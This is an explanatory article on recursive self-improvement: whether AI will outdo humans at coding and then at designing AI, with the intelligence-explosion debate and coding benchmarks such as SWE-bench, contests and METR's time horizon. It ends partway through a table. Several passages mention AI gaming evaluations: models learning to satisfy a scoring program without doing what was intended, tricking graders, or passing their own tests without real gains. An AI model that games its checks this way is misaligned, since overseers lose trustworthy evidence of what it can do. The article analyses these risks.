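# Will AI surpass humans first at writing software and then at designing AI?

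## What the two-step claim says

The two-step claim is that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will surpass people first at writing software and later at designing the next generation of AI systems. People who make this forecast often add that humans may no longer be able to predict or understand the results once machines design their successors. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), the idea of a machine that designs a better machine goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about it, decades before any system could plausibly attempt to design one.

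Today the claim is mostly about large language models, which are neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Companies then train them further to answer questions, write programs and carry out tasks on a computer. An agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, running programs and reading the results as it goes. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both use agents to help build their next models, so the claim now concerns company plans as well as philosophy.

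It consists of three propositions:

1. AI systems surpass people at writing code, that is, at producing program text that does what a given specification asks.
2. AI systems later surpass people at designing AI systems.
3. People then lose the ability to predict or understand the new systems.

Each claim could be true while its neighbours are false. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a future in which machines do most of the labour of AI development but people still set research directions and judge results, so the first claim holds without the second. The second could hold without the third if an AI designed a successor that was easier to inspect than today's models. The third can also hold without the second, since people design today's language models, yet nobody can tell from the billions of numbers inside one why it gave a particular answer. An engineer may still predict a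 new model's test scores quite well from past trends without understanding how the model arrives at its answers.

"Surpass" is vague too. It may mean doing better than an average professional or the best one, at a single task or a whole job. Anthropic sorts its employees' work by how much they must decide themselves. A beginner gets a specified task, such as repairing an export button. Someone more experienced gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. An AI could do better than everyone at the beginner's tasks and still be poor at the senior ones.

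### Three kinds of work

In a hotel's room management program, writing code to a specification might mean writing a function that takes an arrival date, a departure date and a nightly price, and returns the bill. Someone has already decided what the function must do, and anyone can check it by entering dates and comparing the result with the correct bill.

Choosing a software architecture means dividing a program into parts and setting rules for how they interact. The hotel's programmers might separate reservations, payments and e-mails, and let only the reservations part change the list of free rooms. A worse division could produce the same bills on the first day, but when the hotel wants to sell rooms through a travel website a year later, the programmers might have to change twenty parts instead of one. Anthropic calls code good if it works and if another engineer can understand it and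 build on it. Tests can often check the first requirement within minutes, but the second depends heavily on the architecture. Proposition 1 is therefore much easier to satisfy if "writing software" means only writing code to a specification than if it also includes choosing the architecture.

Designing a new AI system is a different kind of work. Suppose a company wants to build a successor to its language model with a fixed amount of computing power. Its researchers must decide how to lay out the neural network, what text to train it on, how to train it, and which of many possible improvements to use computing power on. The network's layout is called the model architecture. All current frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, use an architecture called the Transformer, in which the network uses the surrounding words to determine each word's meaning. The researchers might have to choose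 between a plain Transformer and a mixture-of-experts version, in which only some sections of the network are active for any given word.

"Architecture" has two unrelated senses here. A software architecture divides human-readable program text into parts, and a good one makes the program easy for people to change later. A model architecture is the layout of a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A short program can describe this layout, and most of what the model can do comes from training, so a good model architecture is one that lets the network perform well after training at a given cost. Skill at designing one kind of architecture is weak evidence of skill at designing the other.

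### How a language model is made

The company's work on the successor runs roughly as follows, though in practice the stages overlap and repeat.

The researchers first train small models, some with the plain Transformer and some with the mixture-of-experts layout, and extrapolate from the results to full size. Setting up and running these experiments is mostly coding. Choosing which ones to run, and deciding which results will still hold in a model a thousand times larger, takes judgement. The researchers then use the results to choose the full model's architecture and size. Implementing that decision is also coding.

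Meanwhile, other staff assemble the data. They code when they write programs that collect text, remove duplicates and filter out rubbish. They also make a design choice when they decide how much of the data should be computer code, scientific writing or ordinary web pages.

Pretraining comes next, and it is the longest and most expensive computation. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next fragment of a word. The training program compares the prediction with the actual text and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times across thousands of chips. Keeping those chips working together is a hard engineering problem. But when the error stops falling as it should, somebody has to judge whether to wait, go back to an earlier state or abandon the run.

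In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a scoring program or a second model grades the attempts. Training then makes the kinds of behaviour that earned high grades more likely. Engineers write the tasks and the scoring programs, and they decide what deserves a high grade. That decision matters because a model can learn to satisfy the scoring program without doing what its makers wanted.

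Staff then evaluate the model. They write and run tests, which is coding, and then decide whether an improvement is real and whether the company should release the model.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the same loop from inside an AI lab and stresses that a failure at any point can delay the whole loop. OpenAI classifies its agents' work using a scheme from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scheme divides AI research and development into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Coding in the narrow sense falls mostly under "build" and partly under "run". "Decide", "design" and much of "analyze" require research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust.

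### Why coding should come first

The expected order rests mainly on how quickly and cheaply someone can check the work. A computer can test the hotel's billing function in a fraction of a second, so a model can write thousands of versions and reinforcement learning can reward the ones that pass. SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming ability, similarly gives a model a real codebase and bug report, then uses the project's own tests to check the model's repair.

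A choice between two model architectures is much harder to check, because a company would have to train both at full size, at great expense, to be certain it had chosen well. It will usually train one and never learn how the other would have performed. Small experiments reduce the uncertainty but can mislead. Anthropic let agents work on an open problem in AI safety, with people choosing the problem and writing the scoring rubric. The agents designed every experiment themselves and scored very well, but the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

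*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) states this observation as a law that verification, rather than capability, determines which fields self-improving AI can enter. "Law" is a strong word, since the paper concedes that self-improvement has no predictable relation like the one that links a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. But the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reaches a similar view after reviewing many methods, each of which depends on a reliable signal of whether a change was an improvement.

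Strictly, though, the argument supports the claim that AI will surpass humans first at work that can be checked, whether that work is software or AI research. Making training code run faster is part of AI research, and a computer can score it. Anthropic gives each of its new models such a task, with the goal and the correctness checks fixed in advance. Designing a software architecture to last five years is part of writing software, but no quick test can show whether it will last. AI might well surpass people at some parts of AI research before it does so at software architecture.

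The length of the gap between the two steps depends on how much of AI design needs judgement that can't be checked. Anthropic argues that it may need little. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer arrive years apart, and progress between them consists largely of making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. On this view, AI development could speed up a great deal even if machines never acquired research taste. The company grants that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce such taste. It also notes that when one part of a process speeds up, the slow parts limit the speed of the whole, which is known as Amdahl's law. For example, Anthropic's engineers now merge so much machine-written code that human review has become a bottleneck.

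Der Spiegel (2026) reports a stricter standard from an expert named Yang. He holds that a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would break that goal into smaller tasks by itself. Today people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. Anthropic and Yang agree on what AI cannot yet do but disagree about how much it matters.

### Milestones

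Several groups have defined milestones along this path. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, starts with the automated coder, an AI that can take over an AI company's coding work. This is close to proposition 1 but covers only the software such a company needs. The project's later milestones concern research, so they belong to proposition 2. A superhuman AI researcher would take over choosing and interpreting experiments as well as coding, and a superintelligent AI researcher would be far better than the best human researchers.

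OpenAI uses job titles for its milestones. At a livestream in October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of an "intern-level AI research assistant" and then "a legitimate AI researcher", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. OpenAI now defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and says it has one. It defines the automated AI researcher more loosely, as a system that advances deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI systems behave as their makers intend) under human supervision. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes it as an AI that handles entire research projects autonomously, and according to Fortune (2026) it could set its own research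 questions. These descriptions are compatible, since a system could set its own questions and still work under supervision, but none of them provides a test that an outsider could apply.

A third ladder comes from China. Duan and colleagues, a group of 35 authors by the count of The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), posted *The Last AI Built by Humans* in September 2026 as a preprint, without peer review. They work at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, among other places. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve without human intervention* and Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, describe the levels, which rise with the AI's control over its own improvement:

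1. The AI carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed.
2. It chooses how to improve itself.
3. It determines what new information or experience it needs.
4. It adapts to changes after its makers have put it into use.
5. It improves the methods of improvement, and its successors inherit the better methods.

A robotics experiment shows where the top level begins. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a control program for a simulated two-armed robot, run it, read the record of what went wrong and write a better version. They place this at the first three levels because the control program improved while the model, its tools and its way of diagnosing faults stayed the same. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports that Duan and colleagues also separate two conditions for the fifth level. The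 level is "structural" when later versions inherit and reuse changes to the improvement method, and "effective" only when those versions prove better under comparable budgets and independent assessment.

This ladder ranks control, whereas the other two rank skill, so its levels do not correspond to theirs. An AI could write better code than any human programmer and remain on level 1 if people designed every improvement procedure it followed. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, said in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that the paper describes a gradual handover, in which there may never be an obvious last model built by humans. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, called the idea that AI will start producing better and better AI by itself "nonsense". He argued that real recursive self-improvement would require a system to enhance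 its own hardware and training and to test itself exhaustively in the real world. Whether those requirements are fair depends on how recursive self-improvement is defined.

### What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement has no agreed meaning. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, finds that the definitions all involve feedback from what AI models can do to the improvement of AI models. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply the term to any such feedback. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to produce super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's essay, reserve it for an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Recursive self-improvement is already under way by Karpathy and Musk's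 definition, at any company whose models help to build the next ones, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has not begun by Favaro and Clark's. People who disagree about whether it has started may therefore disagree only about the definition.

Academic definitions vary in the same way. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "designing and creating" a better one, which then does the same. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) requires only that the AI facilitate its own research and development. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an older classification, proposed by Roman Yampolskiy in 2015, that sorts systems by what improves. Some programs only modify themselves, like computer viruses that rewrite their own code. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method, with diminishing returns.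 Strong recursive self-improvement improves the ability to improve.

"Self" is also misleading because it suggests one program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the loop can run through a whole research operation of agents, people, automated tests and computers, and that anyone who calls such a process autonomous must specify how much people do in it, and where. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise models the research system rather than an isolated AI, and allows for strong feedback while many humans still work in that system.

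From here on, recursive self-improvement is used broadly to mean that AI helps make better AI, which then helps more in turn. This covers both a company full of researchers and a laboratory with none, so anyone using the term needs to specify each time whether people still take part. Two stronger possibilities are self-sustaining acceleration and an intelligence explosion. Self-sustaining acceleration, the term METR prefers to focus on, is AI progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. An intelligence explosion is a runaway rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI, though some economists use the phrase only for growth that becomes infinite in finite time.

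## The argument for an intelligence explosion, and the replies

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument in a single paragraph, which most later writers date to 1965. In numbered steps it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
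3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. If it could, an intelligence explosion would follow.
5. So machines would leave human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to invent anything else.

Premise 4 is the easiest to dispute, although Good stated it with the word "unquestionably". Premise 1 is a definition and premise 2 is hard to deny. Premise 3 yields one better machine, but an explosion needs a long series of them, each a large enough improvement on the last. Good's paragraph gives no reason to expect that. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote this step and reply that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or something outside the loop slows it down.

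### From one better machine to a long run of them

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills in much of what Good left out, starting with why the machine could improve on itself and not merely on human work. If people designed the machine, it is at most as good as the best machine people can design. If it is also a better designer than they are, it can design a better machine than any they could, and therefore one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

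Chalmers then divides the forecast into three premises. The first is that AI at least as intelligent as an average person will exist within centuries. The second is that AI more intelligent than the cleverest person will follow within decades. The third is that, within further decades, there will be AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. All three hold only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, lack of interest, deliberate prevention or anything else that stops a system from using an ability it has. This qualification addresses a shift in Good's wording from what a machine *could* design to what *would* happen.

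His case for the second premise depends on people building the first human-level AI with a method they can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level minds, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Machine learning does seem to allow this kind of improvement, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

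The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine, for about that many generations.

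"10% more intelligent" means something only on a particular scale, though, and Chalmers admits that an argument that works on one scale will fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He also offers a version that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It needs one ability that lets systems with more of it build systems with still more, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. His example of the first is programming.

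Chalmers's version suits the two-step claim better than Good's does. Good imagines a machine that surpasses people at everything at once, so no ability comes first. In Chalmers's version, machines could surpass people at programming first. He concedes that programming skill might explode without bringing, say, an ability to solve scientific problems. He expects enough abilities to rise together to make an explosion interesting, but calls how closely they are correlated an open question.

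### Endless improvement can still reach a ceiling

Suppose a machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and builds a successor that scores 110, and each later gain is half the one before it. The scores then run 100, 110, 115, 117.5, 118.75 and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, but none reaches 120, because the gains always total less than 20. Good's premise 3 therefore holds for every generation without leading to an explosion.

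If the first gain is *g* and each later gain is a fraction *r* of the last, with *r* below 1, the gains add up to *g*/(1 − *r*). In this example, where the starting score is 100 and the first gain is 10, the ceiling is 200 if *r* is 0.9 and 1,100 if *r* is 0.99. If *r* is exactly 1, the score rises by 10 each time without limit, and if *r* is above 1, each gain is larger than the last. So a small difference in *r* can matter more than anything in Good's paragraph. A ceiling isn't necessarily reassuring, since 1,100 is eleven times the starting score.

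Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", in which faster machines design still faster ones in less and less time. If the first generation takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, infinitely many generations fit into four years. With steady 10% gains, intelligence would pass every finite level by then, although Chalmers notes that physical limits would prevent this. If the gains halve along with the times, from 10 points to 5 and so on, intelligence that starts at 100 gets ever closer to 120 over the four years without passing it.

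Chalmers himself considers a series like this, with gains of 10%, 5% and 2.5%, and calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of their kind. He still expects returns to hold up. He argues that small differences in design ability can make large differences to what gets designed, and compares Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have invented nothing important. He adds that a limited gain in intelligence and a large gain in speed would together have some of the same effects as an explosion.

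### How large are the returns?

The central question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is how much additional thinking ability a system gets when it uses its thinking to improve itself. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor ran at a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. Some of the neutrons were released after a delay, without which the same *k* would have doubled the count every tenth of a second.

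Yudkowsky sketched three possibilities for AI. If *k* is below 1, the result is a "fizzle". Many computing problems take exponentially more work for each further improvement, so reinvesting the gains soon adds almost nothing, and a million copies of a genius accomplish only a little more than one. If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is a "combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. If *k* is far above 1, the result is an explosion, in which one system rewrites its software or acquires more computers and becomes far more capable than any other. Yudkowsky offered the reactor as an illustration and said it was not evidence about how AI would behave.

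Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, put the same question as a ratio in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes optimization power as the design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance as the amount of that effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. Bostrom's explosive case assumes instead that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent needs half as much effort for the next unit of intelligence. In that model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18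 months.

Bostrom supported the assumption with Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He supposed that computers, with help from better software, had been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that each unit of improvement was getting easier. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, replies that the effort was not constant, because the research needed to keep chips on schedule rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* also finds the case for falling recalcitrance ambiguous, because progress may have accelerated only because more effort went into it. Bostrom's ratio states the question clearly, but his historical evidence doesn't support his answer.

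### Many small gains, or one system pulling ahead

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated, in a long series of blog posts, whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which they called "foom". Hanson doubted that one system would race ahead of the rest of the world. According to Yudkowsky's later summary, which Hanson has not confirmed, the objection is that progress comes from so many contributors across the economy that no single agent supplies more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science, and replacing brains with silicon doesn't change that. The world economy has also grown roughly exponentially for decades, even with many clever people reinvesting their discoveries, which suggests a *k* only slightly above 1.

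Hanson has predicted that, with machine intelligence, the world economy would double in between a month and a year. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether the growth would be widely shared and gradual enough for people to react.

Yudkowsky replied that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in their own brains. Farming, science and computers made humanity richer, but nobody used those gains to enlarge a brain, speed up its neurons or rewrite its basic algorithms. He argued that an AI could do the equivalent, so it should grow much faster than humanity has. He also argued that evolution didn't need exponentially more time for each advance from earlier hominids to modern humans, though he called this version of the point "incredibly oversimplified". He identifies a kind of reinvestment that we can't learn about from economic history, but he doesn't show how much it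 would yield. We also can't infer much from natural selection about how hard the next improvement would be for an engineer.

### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

"The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", a November 2017 essay by François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued that nothing is intelligent in general. Chollet wrote that octopuses and people are each suited to their own way of living, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He also argued that a mind is one part of a larger system. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces a passage in which Chollet wrote that the bottleneck to our intelligence is now our environment, not our brains.

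In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), Yudkowsky answers the theorem with an example about coin tosses. A simple rule predicts each toss from the results so far, so that after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives heads a chance of about two in three. The rule does no better than guessing on a fair coin, but it can learn the bias of any unfair coin. A person does better still, because they also notice when the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails. Neither can predict pure randomness, but the person's intelligence is plainly more general. The theorem gives equal weight to worlds without patterns, and our world has patterns. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also rejected the theorem as a guide to the limits of AI and called it trivial, though he found some valuable criticisms elsewhere in Chollet's essay.

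Chollet's point about surroundings is harder to dismiss. He observed that children who grow up outside human society don't develop normal human intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that human children have always grown up among people, so evolution would not have favored an ability to develop without them. He also pointed to Go, where human skill depends on a culture of teachers and recorded games. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from those records, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none of them and reached a far superhuman level in three days by playing against itself.

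But Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, so a computer can simulate the whole environment. Nobody has a simulator that can test whether a new theory of learning is right or a new drug is safe. AlphaGo Zero therefore shows that machines don't always have to learn from human culture, but Chollet's bottleneck remains wherever the feedback has to come from the world. In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, an interview clip from AI Podcast Clips, Chollet calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but says that it typically doesn't explode, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

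### Harder ideas and slow steps

Thorstad develops this objection with evidence from economics. He disputes the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will keep accelerating until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He thinks such a strong claim needs equally strong evidence, since fast growth often levels off. For example, a well-known 1960 model projected that the human population would become infinite by 2026.

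Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. People catch the easy fish first, and the rest take longer and longer to catch. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that clever machines can't avoid these diminishing returns, because the difficulty lies in the problems rather than the researchers.

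This doesn't settle the matter, however. Chips kept improving exponentially for decades even as each improvement took more research, because the industry kept adding researchers and money. In a self-improvement loop, the machines would supply the extra research, so the outcome depends on whether that supply grows faster than the problems get harder. Thorstad recognises that AI might be a better researcher, and claims only that a fixed amount of research yields less and less, which could be true whether or not an explosion happens.

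Thorstad's other objections also concern size. By Amdahl's law, if engineers speed up the steps that take nine-tenths of a process's time but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Mines, power stations and chip factories take time to build, and transistors are already approaching the size of atoms. Yudkowsky's general reply is that an intelligent system, unlike a heap of uranium, will look for ways round obstacles. It may find some, but Thorstad's objection still holds if there is one important obstacle the system can't get round quickly.

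Thorstad also cites studies in which exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The examples from games are weaker evidence than they seem. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds, a problem with scales that Chalmers had already noticed.

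His criticism of Chalmers's evidence is more damaging. Turing is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design a computer. The computers he designed had no obvious ability to design anything, so they are no evidence of whether the second and third generations of a loop would improve as fast as the first.

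### Hardware, testing and the "self"

Peter Bentley's demand for better hardware and real-world testing is about physical inputs. He also told Live Science that self-improving programs are decades old. In evolutionary computation, for example, a program repeatedly varies its candidate solutions and keeps the ones that work best. So the existence of a self-improvement loop is not evidence of an intelligence explosion. Duan and colleagues, whose five-level ladder prompted his comments, partly agree, acknowledging that self-improvement becomes pointless if building and testing each new model costs more than the model is worth.

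Bentley's requirement is too strict as a definition, because software could improve for several generations on chips that people make. Chalmers accepted that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, but thought foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of machines. The requirement to test is a bigger problem for the idea of a very fast explosion. Even if a machine could design its successor in an afternoon, a year-long trial of each successor would limit progress to about one generation a year.

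In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. He points out that a group of AI agents usually consists of many copies with the same training. If they rely only on their own output, they may converge, much as a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker produces a howl. In his view, something must supply a signal about what counts as better, and something must change that signal when it stops being useful. He accepts that models are getting better at checkable work such as coding, but argues that this doesn't mean they are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves exponentially.

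The question about the self matters little to Good's argument, which applies as well to a whole research operation as to one program. Yudkowsky deliberately wrote of "agencies" to include well-coordinated groups. The question about the signal is more serious, and Salvaggio's comparison illustrates it well. A howling loudspeaker is a feedback loop with a *k* above 1 until the amplifier reaches its limit, but it amplifies the wrong signal. Similarly, a group of AI systems could rapidly become better at passing their own tests without becoming better at designing AI.

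### What argument alone can establish

Thorstad doesn't say that an explosion is physically impossible, and Chalmers claims only a prima facie case that one would happen if nothing intervened. Both positions leave the loop possible, but this kind of reasoning can't establish how strong it is, because that depends on quantities such as the fraction *r* in the series above, which nobody can work out from the definition of intelligence. Fermi understood uranium and neutrons well enough to calculate when his reactor would start, but Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands thinking well enough to make a similar calculation for AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask AI companies for data, such as how quickly their algorithms improve and what share of the technical advances comes from AI.

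## Tests of how well AI writes code

Because computers can check code easily, researchers have been able to test AI's programming in three ways. They ask models to fix bugs from real projects, enter models in programming contests against people, and measure how long professionals take on a range of tasks, then see how long a task AI can complete.

### Bugs from real projects

SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton released in October 2023, contains 2,294 problems from the history of twelve open-source Python projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Each problem began as a bug report or a request that a person later dealt with. If the hotel program from earlier were one of these projects, the report might complain that guests who stay over 29 February pay for one night too few. The test then works like this:

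1. The testers restore the code to its state just before the human repair, and give it to the model with the bug report.
2. The model searches the code for the cause and edits the files. Programmers call a set of edits like this a patch.
3. A program applies the patch and runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some of them failed before the human repair and passed after it, so they check the February bill. Others passed all along, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.
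4. The model gets credit only if every one of these tests passes.

In 2023 the best model solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench. The next year OpenAI had programmers screen out problems that were unclear or unfair, which left a set of 500 called SWE-bench Verified. The best score on that set passed 80% in November 2025 and kept rising.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the full benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A test might, for example, require a function name that isn't in the bug report. A flawless programmer who had to guess at such details could therefore score well below 100%.

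The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which is hard to avoid because the bugs and their fixes have been on the public internet for years. Bad tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, but nobody knows by how much for any given model, so there is no simple way to correct a score. A model that does extremely well may have passed some of the bad tests because it remembered the details they require. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later in 2026 it reported faults in that test too.

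Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests to depend less on any single one, and it has a separate version for software engineering. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 on that version and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 164, although Astra is ahead on the general index. These scores rank models against one another, so they can't show whether either model is better than a human programmer.

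### Would the maintainers accept the code?

The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which changes to accept, may reject a patch even if it passes every test. They will have to maintain the code for years, so they may object that the patch duplicates existing code, ignores the project's conventions, or fixes a symptom of a bug but not its cause.

In August 2025, METR tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The agent passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers judged that none of the passing patches they examined were ready to merge into the project. The patches typically lacked adequate tests or documentation, or had formatting or code quality problems. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing patch. So the agent did useful work, though less than its test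 score suggested.

The sample was small and the model is now old. A larger study from March 2026, which METR's *Notes* summarise, found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the SWE-bench Verified patches that pass the tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. Whenever they wanted changes, they gave a reason: the patch didn't do its main job, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality.

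Maintainers are also inconsistent. METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the reviewers accepted only 68% of them. The figure of one half already accounts for this. But the agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable patches, and says that better prompting or human feedback might close some of the gap. A SWE-bench score probably overstates how much finished work an unsupervised agent delivers.

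### Contests against people

Programming contests avoid some of these difficulties because people and machines attempt the same new problems at the same time. The problems are also fully specified, and nobody has to maintain the code afterwards.

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is the main programming contest for universities. At its world finals in Baku in September 2025, teams of three students, sharing one computer, had five hours to solve 12 problems. A solution counts only if it gives the right output on every hidden test within a time limit. The winning team, from St Petersburg State University, solved 11. OpenAI entered its models in a separate AI track with the same problems and time limit, and they solved all 12. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, which would have put it second among the human teams. Both companies' systems solved a problem that no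 human team did, about how far to open the ducts in a network so that liquid fills a set of reservoirs as fast as possible.

The companies didn't have to share one computer, and they haven't said how much computing power they used, so the result is weak evidence about cost. But AI had almost certainly overtaken the best student programmers at problems of this type by then.

People stayed ahead of AI longer in heuristic contests, where no program can find the perfect answer in time and the best approximation wins. In July 2025 the Japanese company AtCoder invited the 12 top-ranked people to its World Tour Finals in Tokyo and gave them ten hours for one problem, steering a group of robots across a grid in as few operations as possible. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who had once worked at OpenAI, won, and OpenAI's model came second. That December an agent from the Tokyo company Sakana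 AI won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests against about 800 entrants, though the field was weaker than in the finals and the contest lasted only four hours.

### METR's time horizon

A contest compares AI with people on tasks of one length, while METR's time horizon covers tasks that take from seconds to days. Forecasters have come to rely on the time horizon more than any other measure. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

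METR introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), after noticing that agents usually had the skills for each step of a job but struggled to carry out many steps in a row. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. METR estimates the length of tasks for which it has no reliable timings.

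An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Staff check the runs for cheating, such as tricking the scoring program, and fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success for each length of task. It has the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives 0.8. With *h* at four hours and β at 1, that is one hour.

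The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. An agent may succeed reliably at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail reliably at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

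In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated its figures for 14 models. The table uses figures from METR (2026) for models up to Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%, so the table's figures for the latest of these models are probably a little high. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

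| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
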